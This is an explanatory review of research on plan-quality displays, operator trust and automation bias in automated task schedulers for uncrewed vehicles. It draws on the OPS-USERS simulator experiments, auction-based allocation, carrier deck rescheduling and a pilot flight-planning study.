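# Plan-quality displays and operator trust in automated schedulers for uncrewed vehicles

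## What does an operator decide when a scheduler proposes a plan?

An automated scheduler for uncrewed vehicles is software that decides which vehicle does which task and when. The vehicles may be aircraft, boats or ground robots, and their work includes search, surveillance and disaster relief. In a collaborative design, the software proposes a schedule and a human operator puts it into effect, changes it or rejects it. A plan-quality display is any part of the operator's screen that shows how good the proposed schedule is, such as a score, a forecast of the outcome or a comparison with the current plan. Designers hope these displays will help operators accept good plans and catch bad ones. Most of the evidence on whether they do comes from small simulator experiments, many of them with students.

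The case for schedulers rests partly on reducing staffing. Clare (2013) noted in *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles*, an MIT doctoral thesis, that an uncrewed vehicle typically needed several operators, often more than a comparable crewed one. The US Department of Defense had wanted for nearly a decade to reverse that ratio, so that one person could supervise many vehicles. This is difficult because ten tasks can be divided among four vehicles and ordered in just over a billion ways, and the schedule must be reconsidered whenever a new target appears. Cummings, How and colleagues (2011), in *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, described a planner that produced a schedule of this size in under a second. It used an auction in which each vehicle bid for the tasks that would add most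 to the score of its own plan, and the highest bidder got the task. Such methods do not guarantee the best possible schedule.

The scheduler needs a person because it rates schedules only on what its designers included in its objective function. This function is usually a weighted sum of goals, such as area searched and high-priority tasks completed, and its value for a schedule is the plan score. Clare calls schedulers "brittle" because anything left out of the function has no effect on the score. The planner that Cummings and colleagues used modelled uncertainty about the targets but not about the vehicles' condition, so a vehicle with a doubtful engine would have counted the same as a sound one. It also planned its search only four waypoints ahead, because the computation grows exponentially with path length. It could therefore keep searching nearby ground and leave unsearched a distant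 area that the operator had good reason to suspect.

Human help improved performance on some tasks in that study. Thirty-one participants each ran three simulated ten-minute missions. The analysis compared nine of them, who had worked with the planner as instructed and changed about 30% of its plans, with a single operator who approved every plan and added nothing. The nine covered up to 30% more area on average, although this advantage disappeared when new plans came only every two minutes, and they found up to 50% more targets. They did no better at keeping track of targets already found or at neutralising hostile ones. The comparison favours the human side because the researchers picked the nine afterwards, and they were also the best performers of the 31. The operator who approved every plan also never created a search task, so the benefit of editing or refusing plans can't be separated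 from the benefit of adding tasks.

### One decision, step by step

In OPS-USERS, the MIT simulator used in both of these works, when a search aircraft detects a moving object, the operator labels it hostile, unknown or friendly and gives it a priority. This changes the task list, so the current schedule may no longer be the best one available.

The scheduler computes a new schedule and compares its score with the current schedule's. If the predicted gain is large enough (5% in the version Clare describes, 10% in Cummings and colleagues' version), a button flashes and a tone sounds. Pressing the button opens a screen with the current and proposed schedules side by side.

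The operator then inspects the new plan, checking what it gains, which tasks it leaves out, and whether the latest orders make those omissions matter. To test a change, the operator can drag an omitted task into the plan, which is called a what-if assignment. The scheduler tries to build a schedule that includes the task, and the screen shows the consequences before the vehicles receive any instructions. If there is too little time or fuel, or if a more important task conflicts with it, the scheduler drops the task again.

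The operator can now accept the original proposal, accept the edited version, or cancel and keep the current schedule. Cancelling does not give the operator manual control, since operators in this system cannot steer individual vehicles or switch the scheduler off, and the schedule they keep is normally one that the scheduler produced earlier. Ignoring the flashing button has the same effect as cancelling, and 22 of the 31 participants ignored the prompts either largely or some of the time. The acceptance rate therefore depends on whether unopened proposals are counted as refusals.

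An intervention is any operator action that steers the scheduler, whether or not an alert prompted it. Clare counts four kinds: creating a search task, requesting a new schedule, changing the objective function and making a what-if assignment.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Most of the terms for describing how an operator thinks about a scheduler come from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on trust between people and trust in machines. It defines trust as an attitude, a person's expectation that an agent, here the scheduler, will help achieve the person's goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is behaviour, which here means letting the scheduler's output determine what the vehicles do. Its most visible form is acceptance, the decision to put a proposed plan into effect. On this account, beliefs about the automation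 shape trust, trust shapes an intention, and the intention leads to an action if circumstances allow. Circumstances often interfere, and a busy operator may leave a trusted scheduler's proposal unopened or accept a plan from a distrusted scheduler because there is no time to do anything else.

Lee and See name three kinds of information that trust can be based on. Performance is what the automation does and how well it has done it so far. Process is how it works and whether that method suits the situation. Purpose is what its designers built it for. A plan score is mostly information about performance. The fact that a scheduler searches only four waypoints ahead is information about process, and an operator who knows it can work out where the next plan is likely to be weak.

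Trust calibration is the match between an operator's trust and what the automation can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the automation's capability, and it is likely to lead to misuse, which means relying on automation for tasks it can't do well enough. Lee and See cite the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Undertrust, which Lee and See call "distrust", is trust that falls short of the automation's capability. It leads people to reject automation that would have helped them, as some paper mill operators did with automated controllers.

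Calibration in this sense is about the general level of trust, and getting that level right is not enough. Lee and See add resolution, which is how finely trust distinguishes between degrees of capability, and specificity, which is whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments or to the system as a whole. The results of Cummings and colleagues show why an operator would need both. Their planner kept track of found targets 79% to 99% of the time, with no measurable benefit from human help, but it searched worse alone than with a good operator. An operator should therefore have had high trust in it for tracking and lower trust for searching, rather than one level of trust for both.

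### How researchers measure them

Most studies nevertheless measure trust with a single number. In *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) found thirty measures in use. The most popular published questionnaire is a twelve-item checklist from 2000, which later work has found less sensitive than other scales and biased towards positive answers. Scales that researchers make up for their own studies, often one question long, are even more common. Where no trust rating exists, analysts use a proxy. Clare had only operators' ratings, from 1 to 5, of their satisfaction with the scheduler's plans, and used those as the proxy.

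Some studies infer trust from what operators do instead of using a questionnaire. One measure is the acceptance rate, the share of proposals that the operator puts into effect, so four acceptances out of five give a "trust rate" of 0.8. Other studies count how often people take over from the automation or check its work, and treat a high count as a sign of low trust. But factors other than trust also affect behaviour. Kohn and colleagues point out that busy people may go along with automation because they have no attention to spare, and that people become more self-reliant when the stakes are high. They therefore recommend pairing behavioural measures with self-reports. Behaviour is also hard to interpret in scheduling because steering the software is part of the operator's job. Someone who creates many search tasks may distrust the scheduler, or may understand its short planning horizon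 and be compensating for it.

A high trust rating alone cannot show good calibration, because it doesn't measure the scheduler's capability. A rating of six out of seven may suit a scheduler whose plans nearly always help and be far too high for one whose plans often do harm. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) argues that calibration is a relation between trust and capability, and criticizes current research because much empirical work still asks for one global rating. No standard replacement has emerged. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review, reports no consensus on how to measure appropriate reliance, which it defines as taking advice only when the advice is correct or when the person can tell correct advice from incorrect. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) observes that researchers treat calibration and appropriate reliance as separate ideas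 but measure them in largely the same way, often by how frequently people follow the system's predictions. These papers concern advice from AI systems in general rather than vehicle scheduling, but the same difficulty applies there.

### Ten proposals

Suppose a scheduler proposes ten plans during a mission. Seven are better than the current plan and three are worse. Operator A accepts all ten, while Operator B accepts six of the better plans and one of the worse ones.

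| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 10 of 10 (100%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Correct acceptance (good plans accepted) | 7 of 7 (100%) | 6 of 7 (86%) |
| Correct refusal (bad plans refused) | 0 of 3 (0%) | 2 of 3 (67%) |
| Right decisions overall | 7 of 10 (70%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |

Only the rate of correct refusal shows that A never distinguished good plans from bad ones. Both operators might give the scheduler the same trust rating afterwards. A's higher acceptance rate may well mean that A trusted the scheduler more, and a designer who wanted operators to use it might count A as the success.

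B's acceptance rate equals the share of good plans, 70%, but that match alone does not show that B is calibrated. An operator who accepted seven of the ten plans at random would have the same acceptance rate, and would on average accept 70% of the good plans and refuse 30% of the bad ones. That comes to 58% right decisions, compared with 70% for accepting everything. B did well by refusing the right plans, and showing this requires both the share of good plans B accepted and the share of bad plans B refused.

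Whether B's mission goes better than A's depends on how much a good plan gains on average, *g*, and how much a bad one loses on average, *l*. A ends with 7*g* − 3*l* and B with 6*g* − *l*, so B does better whenever *l* is more than half of *g*, ignoring the time B spent on inspection. If bad plans do little harm and the operator has other work to do, A's habit may be sensible.

Research on AI advice uses two similar rates. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) defines over-reliance as the share of cases with wrong advice in which the user switches to it, and under-reliance as the share of cases with right advice in which the user does not switch. By analogy, A has 100% over-reliance and 0% under-reliance, and B has 33% and 14%. The analogy is imperfect because the study counts only cases in which the user had first given a different answer, and an operator with four vehicles in motion seldom has a complete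 schedule in mind before the proposal arrives.

Applying the example to a real experiment raises two problems. First, with only three bad proposals, one click changes the rate of correct refusal by 33 percentage points, so a short mission gives only a rough estimate of any one operator's rate. Second, the experimenter has to supply a standard other than the scheduler's score for deciding which plans are bad. In OPS-USERS an alert normally means that the new plan scores higher than the old one, so all ten proposals would be improvements by the scheduler's own measure.

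Operator A's record also fits automation bias, which Clare describes as a tendency to disregard contradictory information, or not to look for it, once an automated solution is on the screen and the operator takes it to be correct. The record does not prove automation bias, because A may have studied all ten plans and misjudged three, or had no time to study any. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter needs to know what A looked at before accepting a plan, for instance whether A opened the list of omitted tasks or tried a what-if assignment.

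Automation bias leads to two kinds of error, which *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* describes as following an incorrect recommendation (commission) and missing a critical event that the system did not flag (omission). Accepting a plan that pulls the last aircraft away from a sector where headquarters has just reported a target is an error of commission, and it lowers the rate of correct refusal. If the operator fails to notice that no vehicle has visited that sector because no alert sounded, the error is one of omission. Acceptance rates can't measure this second kind of error because it doesn't involve a proposal.

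## What does a plan-quality display show, and what does its score leave out?

An operator deciding whether to accept a plan has to judge it mostly from the screen. Plan-quality displays can show four kinds of information. A plan score rates the schedule by the objective function. A projected outcome forecasts what will happen if the vehicles carry out the schedule. Some displays add the uncertainty of that forecast, as a range or a probability. Others compare the results so far with the level expected by that point in the mission. Each kind calls for a different check, as the invented examples below show.

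| Information | Example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Plan score | 0.71, against 0.60 for the current plan | Repeat the calculation, and ask whether the weights and the forecasts behind it are right |
| Projected outcome | The vehicles will keep track of 80% of known targets | Compare with the share they do track |
| Uncertainty of the projection | Between 65% and 90%, nine times out of ten | Count how often results fall outside the range over many missions |
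| Results against an expected level | 40% of the area searched after eight minutes, when 50% was expected | Measure the area again, and ask whether 50% was realistic |

The score is the hardest of these to check because it mixes forecasts with preferences. Operators can compare the forecasts with what happens on a mission, but not the weights, which only express how much the designers cared about each goal. An operator may therefore object to a score of 0.71 because the vehicles are likely to track fewer targets than the scheduler assumes, or because the operator cares more about searching than the designers did. If the screen shows only the number, the operator can't tell which objection applies.

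### The plot, the alert and the comparison tool

OPS-USERS (Onboard Planning System for UxVs Supporting Expeditionary Reconnaissance and Surveillance) puts one operator in charge of two search aircraft, an uncrewed boat and an armed aircraft. The main screen is a map with a timeline of mission events, a chat window for orders and intelligence, and a small graph called the performance plot. Clare's doctoral thesis describes the plot's two lines as plan scores, blue for the current score and red for the predicted one.

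Earlier, Cummings and colleagues and Clare (2010), in *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, a master's thesis on the same simulator, called the lines expected and actual performance. An operator who learned those labels could easily read the blue line as a record of how the mission is going. That reading is wrong if the line is a plan score, as the later thesis says. The line could then stay high even if the vehicles had found no targets, because the current plan still scored well under the scheduler's formula. A version of the plot built for a later experiment added a reference line to show what level of performance to expect.

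Operators can see some actual results on the map, where a grey overlay marks ground that may still contain undetected targets. Neither screen shows how uncertain the plan's projections are, and a planner that does not model uncertainty in the vehicles could not have calculated it.

The alert shows only whether the new plan's gain in score reaches the 5% or 10% threshold. It does not show which goal the new plan serves better or what that plan sacrifices. In Cummings and colleagues' experiment, the planner could typically produce a theoretically improved plan every ten seconds, but the researchers held these plans back so that the alert came about every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. The alert therefore did not mark when a better plan became available.

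Operators compare plans in the Schedule Comparison Tool, which they can open at any time. It shows three shapes side by side. The grey one on the left is the current schedule, the green one on the right is the scheduler's proposal, and the blue one in the middle is the working schedule, which starts as a copy of the proposal and changes as the operator edits it. The upper half of each shape is a grid showing how much of the map the vehicles are projected to search under that schedule, with no range around the projection. Each shape also has a three-rung ladder showing the percentage of high-, medium- and low-priority tasks that the schedule includes. A task counts once it is scheduled, so a full ladder is not evidence that the vehicles will finish every task.

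To let operators compare plans at a glance, the designers drew the shapes so that the best plan has the most colour. This makes the comparison fast, but it may introduce a second set of weights, because the amount of colour depends partly on how large the grid and the ladder are on the screen. If those proportions differ from the weights in the objective function, the plan with the most colour can differ from the plan with the highest score.

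What-if assignments show what the operator would give up by making a particular change, which neither the plot nor the alert can show. The blue shape changes with each trial to show the effect on coverage and on the other tasks. This can reveal a trade-off that the score doesn't show. However, the preview comes from the same planner and uses the same assumptions, so if the planner is wrong about how long a task takes, the preview will be wrong too.

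The preview can also differ from what the vehicles later do, because accepting a schedule sends them only a list of tasks in order of priority, which they then divide among themselves. In Cummings and colleagues' experiment, opening the comparison tool to check a plan hid the map, because the two alternated on a single display.

### What the scheduler maximises

OPS-USERS allocates tasks with the consensus-based bundle algorithm (CBBA). *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) presented CBBA as a way for a fleet to divide work without a central controller. Each vehicle first selects a bundle of tasks and bids for them, then exchanges bids with neighbouring vehicles to settle the contested ones. These two phases alternate until the vehicles agree on who does what. To allocate tasks, the vehicles need to share only their bids, not their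 positions or routes, which keeps the method fast.

The auction is meant to maximise the total of the vehicles' plan scores, but it can miss the best total because it gives priority to the highest single bid. Suppose an aircraft and a boat each have time for one task. The aircraft would gain 10 points from task A, which is at sea, and 9 from task B, which is on land. The boat would gain 9 from task A and can't reach task B. The aircraft wins task A with the highest bid, 10, which leaves the boat with nothing to do and the total at 10. If the aircraft had taken task B and the boat task A, the total would have been 18.

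In this simple auction, with one task per vehicle, the total is always at least half of the best possible total. Each award rules out at most two awards from the best schedule, one that gives the same vehicle a different task and one that gives the same task to a different vehicle. Neither can be worth more than the award the auction made, because a higher bid would have won first. The best total is therefore at most twice the auction's total.

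Engineers call a method with such a guarantee "provably good but suboptimal." Its score can't fall below a known fraction of the best possible score, but a higher-scoring schedule may exist. The guarantee covers the worst case, so a scheduler guaranteed only half of the best possible score may typically score much higher.

The guarantee has conditions. When vehicles take several tasks each, the guaranteed minimum of one half still holds if adding a task to a long plan never gains more than adding it to a short one. Two photographs that are useful only as a pair would break this condition, since neither would receive a worthwhile bid alone. Choi and colleagues also rely on assumptions about the scoring scheme to prove that the auction always ends in an assignment in which no two vehicles claim the same task, and that the result has a provable worst case. Cummings and colleagues add that the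 communication network must be strongly connected, so that a message from any vehicle can reach every other one, through intermediaries if necessary.

Choi and colleagues also found that the method still produces conflict-free assignments when the vehicles have inconsistent information about the situation. This helps coordinate the fleet, but a conflict-free assignment can still send vehicles to the wrong places. The guarantee is also limited because it covers only the score, so a schedule within 1% of the best possible score is still poor if the objective function rates the wrong things.

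### One proposal under different weights

Suppose the objective function rates each plan from 0 to 1 on two goals, tracking known targets and covering new ground. The current plan rates 0.60 on both. The scheduler finds an alternative that raises tracking to 0.80 and lowers coverage to 0.50. With a weight of 0.7 on tracking and 0.3 on coverage, the alternative scores 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.71. With the weights reversed, it scores 0.3 × 0.80 + 0.7 × 0.50 = 0.59. The current plan scores 0.60 with both sets of weights.

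| Weight on tracking | Weight on coverage | Current plan | Alternative | Difference | Alert at 5% | Alert at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.71 | +18% | Sounds | Sounds |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.65 | +8% | Sounds | Silent |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.62 | +3% | Silent | Silent |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.59 | −2% | Silent | Silent |

The vehicles would follow the same routes in every row. Whether the alternative counts as an improvement depends only on whether tracking has more than a third of the weight. The alert threshold also affects whether the operator is told about it.

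The weights determine how much gain in one goal offsets a loss in another. If tracking has a weight of 0.7 and coverage 0.3, a gain of about 0.04 in tracking offsets a loss of 0.10 in coverage, so a plan that gains 0.20 in tracking for that loss gets a higher score. With the weights reversed, offsetting the same loss takes a gain of about 0.23, so the same plan gets a lower score. Designers normally set the weights before the mission, when they can't know how the operator's orders will change, though some versions of OPS-USERS let operators set them.

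When an alert depends on a percentage gain, plans that share more work need a larger difference in score to trigger it. Suppose that both plans also include the same routine tasks, worth 1 point in total. The scores become 1.71 and 1.60, and the gain falls from 18% to 7%, although the choice between the plans has not changed. An alert set at 10% would no longer go off.

A weighted sum of this kind also treats every loss of 0.10 in coverage alike. The score falls by the same amount whether the vehicles give up empty water or the approach to a harbour, unless somebody has entered the harbour as a task. It also falls equally whether coverage drops from 0.60 to 0.50 or from 0.15 to 0.05, though an operator might consider the second drop far more serious. Clare's master's thesis cites Howe and colleagues, who built a scheduler for the US Air Force's satellite control network. They doubted that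 designers could write down a person's complete objective function in advance, partly because people's evaluations are probably non-linear. The thesis also cites Hanson and colleagues, who observed that operators planning routes for several aircraft thought more about tactical goals than about numerical optimisation.

Some operators noticed the mismatch themselves. In surveys from an earlier OPS-USERS experiment, summarised in the master's thesis, about 35% of participants expressed frustration with the planner, and one wrote that it "doesn't have same priorities I do". Such comments indicate that the disagreement was at least partly about goals, though they can't establish that the planner's schedules were worse than the ones these operators wanted.

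In OPS-USERS, frequently accepting new plans may reduce the area searched, even if each plan has a higher score. Unless the operator creates a search task, the vehicles search mainly in spare time between tasks such as tracking. Cummings and colleagues report that under one operator, who approved every plan and added no search tasks, the vehicles covered steadily more area as the interval between proposals lengthened from 30 to 120 seconds. They suggest this is probably because each new plan releases more tasks to the vehicles, which leaves less time for searching. The evidence is thin, with one operator and nine runs at each interval, and the overall statistical test, which also included the collaborating participants, found no significant effect of the interval.

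### Scores as forecasts on a carrier deck

Even if the operator agrees with the weights, the score is only as good as the forecasts that go into it. In *Comparing the Performance of Expert User Heuristics and an Integer Linear Program* (2013), Ryan, Banerjee and colleagues tested an optimiser against the rules of thumb that supervisors use to reschedule launches and landings on aircraft carriers. Supervisors did this work without computerised decision support, and the Navy had never written the rules down. The researchers consulted more than two dozen experienced naval personnel and identified nine rules, such as changing the schedule as little as possible and spreading the work evenly across the deck's equipment.

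The optimiser set the time at which each aircraft should begin each of its tasks. For every task, it estimated the finishing time and multiplied it by the aircraft's priority, a number from 1 to 5. It added up the results to score each schedule and searched for the lowest score. Safety requirements were limits that no schedule could break. The time estimates were averages that included the expected time for the crew to arrive.

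The test used a simulated deck with crewed and uncrewed aircraft, and each scenario involved an equipment or aircraft failure that called for a new schedule. In the simplest, a launch catapult broke down. In the moderate one, one returning aircraft leaked fuel and another leaked hydraulic fluid. In the most complex, a returning aircraft leaked fuel just as two uncrewed aircraft had to take off. A single operator applied the rules by hand in one condition and used the optimiser in another, with 30 runs of each scenario in each condition. A third condition kept the original schedule for comparison. The study therefore tested the rules as written and can't show how well experienced supervisors would do or how much operators differ.

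The rules did better on 11 of the 17 measures, the optimiser on three, and they tied on three. Most of the differences were small. On mission duration, the main measure, the optimiser was faster in the moderate scenario (54.4 minutes against 55.5), the rules were faster in the complex one (45.9 against 47.2), and neither was significantly faster in the simple one. This is weak evidence that rules of thumb are better than optimisation in general, but the reasons the optimiser did worse are directly relevant to what a plan score can forecast.

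After the catapult failure, the optimiser's schedules kept both aircraft and crew active for longer than the supervisors' rules did, though the increase for crew was only about one minute per person. Ryan and colleagues attribute this to the optimiser's crew estimates, which used an expected arrival time and ignored where crew members were standing. The supervisors' rules reflected years of experience with how crews move. Adding the crew to the optimiser would have made it too slow to use during operations.

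In the complex scenario, the optimiser's formula left out a source of delay. The rule-based schedule moved the leaking aircraft to the front of the landing order and pushed those ahead of it back by one place. The optimiser moved the leaking aircraft forward by only one place but changed the position of almost every other aircraft. Each change caused a small delay, which the researchers had not deliberately built into the simulation. Together, these delays cancelled the benefit of landing the leaking aircraft earlier. The mission took about a minute longer than when nobody changed the schedule, even though the unchanged schedule left the leaking aircraft in its original place. An operator who used the optimiser's formula to compare the current and proposed schedules would not have seen these delays.

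The optimiser took shortcuts so that it could stop within half a second, but by its own formula its schedules were never more than about 2% worse than the optimal ones, which a standard program took longer to find. That shortfall might explain part of a one-minute difference in a 47-minute mission. A faster computer could remove the shortfall today, but the formula would still omit the delays.

The moderate scenario shows a different omission. The rule-based schedule moved the aircraft with the fuel leak forward 11 places in the landing order, while the optimiser moved it only one. Both schedules landed it before its fuel fell to the emergency level. The optimiser treated that level as pass or fail, so a wide margin counted for little, and it gave up margin to finish the mission sooner. Its schedules were no less safe in these runs, and Ryan and colleagues suggest that the experts' rules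 may be more cautious than necessary. They also suggest that removing the margin could lower operators' trust in the planner, although they did not test this.

Even without missing costs, forecasts based on average times can be too optimistic. Suppose that two aircraft must both be ready before the next step can begin, and each is independently equally likely to take 8 or 12 minutes. Each takes 10 minutes on average, so a planner that uses averages predicts that the step can start after 10 minutes. But both aircraft will be ready after 8 minutes only a quarter of the time. Otherwise the wait is 12 minutes, so the true average is 11. The carrier deck has many such dependencies. For example, adjacent catapults can't launch at the same time. Ryan and colleagues also warn that estimates of how long a task will take "may be highly inaccurate".

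Choosing the plan with the highest score makes the problem worse. Suppose the current plan and ten alternatives are all worth exactly 0.60. If each estimate is independently as likely to be 0.05 too high as 0.05 too low, at least one alternative will almost certainly appear to be worth 0.65. That apparent gain of 8% would set off an alert with a 5% threshold, even though no alternative is better than the current plan. Real schedules for the same mission share many tasks, so their errors overlap and the effect should be smaller.

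Overlapping errors also explain why a score can be a poor forecast and still rank plans correctly. If the scheduler overestimates the speed of every aircraft, it may overrate the current plan and the proposal by the same amount, so the better plan still scores higher. The ranking fails when the error affects one plan more than the other, as it did on the carrier deck, where delays mainly affected the schedule with the most changes. Operators therefore have reason to look more closely at proposals that make many changes for a small gain in score.

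## Do operators accept the plans that the score favours?

Many OPS-USERS operators left proposals unopened, so they never judged whether a higher-scoring plan was worth adopting. Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, studied how this affected missions. Their study appears to be the 31-participant experiment described earlier, in which nine participants followed the prompts as instructed and 22 ignored at least some of them.

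According to Clare's master's thesis, operators who worked well with the scheduler (the researchers called them "Consenters") performed significantly better and had a lower workload. Operators who ignored the prompts and requested new schedules in quick succession increased their own workload and kept the vehicles from working at full capacity. Because these operators were using the scheduler heavily, ignoring a prompt does not reliably indicate distrust.

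In this study, operators counted as consenting if they considered a plan when prompted, whether or not they accepted it. The results therefore support considering plans when prompted, but they don't show that operators should accept the highest-scoring plan.

Even the advice to follow prompts is based on a comparison of self-selected groups. Participants with video game experience tended to work with the scheduler more, and they performed better. Those with negative attitudes towards uncrewed aircraft performed worse. Skill at games could make people both quicker to answer prompts and better at the mission. If so, training other operators to answer prompts would improve their performance by less than the difference between the groups.

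### Letting operators choose the goals

After participants complained that the planner did not share their priorities, Clare helped develop a version of OPS-USERS that let operators change the objective function during a mission. In *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* (2012), Clare, Cummings and colleagues tested this version with 30 students and researchers. Their average age was 21, and only one had any military service. Each ran two 20-minute missions, one with fixed orders and one with orders that changed every five minutes. The changing orders began with a search during which attacks were forbidden and ended with an order to destroy every hostile target.

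Ten participants worked with a fixed objective function, which rewarded assigning as many tasks as possible, weighted by priority, and getting vehicles to them quickly. The other twenty could choose among five goals: covering new ground, carrying out search and loiter tasks created by the operator, tracking known targets, destroying hostile ones and saving fuel. Ten of them could select only one goal at a time, and ten could select any combination. Selected goals had a weight of 1.0 and unselected goals a weight of 0.05, except for destroying hostile targets, which had a weight of zero when unselected so that the scheduler would not plan attacks without permission. Operators could not set weights in between because the researchers were concerned that people adjust too little from the number they start with.

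These weights greatly affect the score. In the earlier example, the current plan rates 0.60 on both tracking and coverage, while the alternative rates 0.80 on tracking and 0.50 on coverage. The scores below leave out the other three goals.

| Goals selected | Current plan | Alternative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking only | 0.630 | 0.825 | +31% |
| Coverage only | 0.630 | 0.540 | −14% |
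| Both | 1.200 | 1.300 | +8% |

An operator who cares about both goals but can select only one will see the same alternative change from a large improvement to a clear loss when they switch goals. This may be why participants limited to one goal changed the objective function an average of 28.3 times per mission, compared with 12.4 times for those who could combine goals. They made at least one change 67% of the times they opened the comparison tool, compared with 36% for the other group. Four of the ten restricted participants complained in writing about the limit.

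Choosing the goals made no significant difference to the area searched, the number of targets found, the time spent tracking them or the number of hostile targets destroyed. But a study with groups of ten can easily miss a real effect. A simple comparison of two groups that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large.

Participants who could combine goals nevertheless rated their own performance higher than the other two groups did, and reported more confidence. Satisfaction with the scheduler's plans, which Clare's doctoral thesis uses as a proxy for trust, did not differ significantly between the groups. Clare and colleagues argue that letting operators combine goals can help build trust, but their evidence is indirect.

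The researchers also measured situation awareness, or how well an operator knows what is happening in the mission. Participants had to relabel unknown targets as hostile or friendly when intelligence reports identified them. Both groups that could choose goals did this more accurately than the group with the fixed function. Participants also answered questions about the mission in the chat window, and those who could combine goals were the most accurate. One of the two comparisons behind that result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057), and the paper is inconsistent about which one.

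The p-values probably overstate the evidence for better awareness and higher ratings. The overall tests on these measures treated 60 observations from 30 people, who each ran two missions, as if they came from 60 different people. Two missions by the same person tend to be similar, so they provide less information than two missions by different people.

The extra control did not appear to overload anyone. The three groups were busy for a similar share of the mission, rated their workload similarly and spent about the same time in the comparison tool. About four minutes into the mission with changing orders, participants with the fixed function answered a chat question more slowly than both other groups. Near the end, they were slower than the group that could combine goals. Clare and colleagues take the faster replies as a sign of spare mental capacity, though there were no such differences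 in the mission with constant orders.

Selecting a single goal helped when the orders also named only one. In the first five minutes of the changing mission, when the priority was to search, participants limited to one goal found more targets than either other group. But three of them destroyed a hostile target while attacks were forbidden, and nobody in the other groups did. If three of the 30 participants would have broken this rule with any version, the chance of all three being in the single-goal group is about 3%. Clare and colleagues think the frequent changes probably made errors more likely, but they could not rule out inexperience, poor training or a badly designed interface.

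Participants in all three groups found more targets when the orders changed, 11% more on average. The new orders may have helped by reminding them of their goals or by giving them more specific guidance. The researchers could not separate these two effects, and neither depends on choosing what the score measures.

The comparison with the fixed function has another weakness, because the groups differed in more than the freedom to choose goals. The fixed function had no separate terms for area coverage or fuel, and that group's screen did not list five goals. Either difference could have affected operators' awareness. The two groups that could choose goals shared the same five terms, so comparing them avoids this problem. In that comparison too, being able to combine goals raised operators' confidence.

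### Why confidence can rise when results do not

An earlier experiment by Forest and colleagues, which Clare and colleagues summarise, found a sharper split between what people preferred and how well they did. Six participants planned missions for several uncrewed aircraft before take-off, with up to 15 minutes for each plan. They were told to maximise the value of the targets and minimise mission time. Some versions of the software let them adjust the weights on five factors, including risk and distance. They gave the highest rating to the version that gave them the most control and trusted its solutions more. But the best plans, judged by target value and time, came from a version in which they couldn't change the weights.

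The participants later confirmed that they had applied their own limits on risk and considered factors beyond the two in their instructions. Plans that were worse by the researchers' standards may therefore have been better by their own. With six participants, this is only suggestive, but it shows why a designer needs to decide whose goals count before judging whether a plan improved.

In the 2012 experiment, the five goals were closely related to the measures of success, so that kind of mismatch is a less likely explanation. Choosing goals may instead have removed a disagreement about priorities without making the scheduler's forecasts more accurate. The proposals would then look more sensible to the operator even if the vehicles achieved no more. One participant who could combine goals still complained, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things." Clare and colleagues conclude that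 trust fell when plans did not seem logical, whatever their quality. If that is right, trust can also rise because plans seem more logical, even if they are no better.

The new controls may also have replaced other ways of steering the scheduler. Participants with the fixed function could still create search tasks and make what-if assignments, so they may have reached similar schedules with more effort. That would explain why participants with the new controls replied to chat messages faster but did not achieve better missions. Clare's master's thesis describes a similar result from Bruni and Cummings's study of missile planning. Planners who could rank the criteria for an automated search needed fewer steps than those who worked more manually, but their plans were no better.

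Letting operators set the weights to match their goals also makes the score less useful as an independent check. When designers set the weights, a low score can alert operators that their preferred plan sacrifices something the designers considered important. Suppose instead that an operator selects coverage as the goal and forgets to change it when headquarters orders close tracking. The scheduler will propose plans that neglect tracking, and those plans will score well. The operator may take the high score as confirmation, although it only shows that the plan serves the selected goal.

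### Pilots and a bad suggestion

Unlike the researchers in these experiments, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, deliberately included a bad plan and tested how operators responded to it. They asked 30 airline pilots, who had flown commercially for an average of 9,300 hours, to decide how an aircraft already in flight should deal with storms ahead. Ten pilots used each of three versions of a planning system, and all 30 worked through the same four cases.

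In the first version, pilots sketched routes on a map and the computer calculated the fuel, arrival time and best altitudes. The second version added a tool that found the shortest route within limits the pilot set on turbulence and rain. The third had both tools and displayed a suggested route before the pilot began planning each case. This route avoided all forecast turbulence and rain. Pilots in every version could compare routes by fuel, time and distance, but none saw a single overall score.

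The table shows how many of the ten pilots in each group chose the computer's route. For Cases 2 and 4, the count includes any route that passed the storm on the same side as the computer's.

| Case | Quality of the computer's route | Sketching only | Could request a route | Saw a suggestion first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reasonable | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | Better than the main alternative | 6 | 9 | 10 |
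| 3 | Poor | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | Reasonable, but closer to the storm's path | 5 | 5 | 7 |

Case 3 tested a bad suggestion on a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, with thunderstorms scattered along the way. The computer treated the weather forecast as certain and suggested an eastern route between two severe storms that could have grown together. Four of the ten pilots who were shown this route at the start chose it, compared with one of the ten who sketched their own routes. This fits the idea that an early suggestion leads people to accept poor plans, but the numbers are too small to establish it. Even if the early suggestion had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur about 30% of the time.

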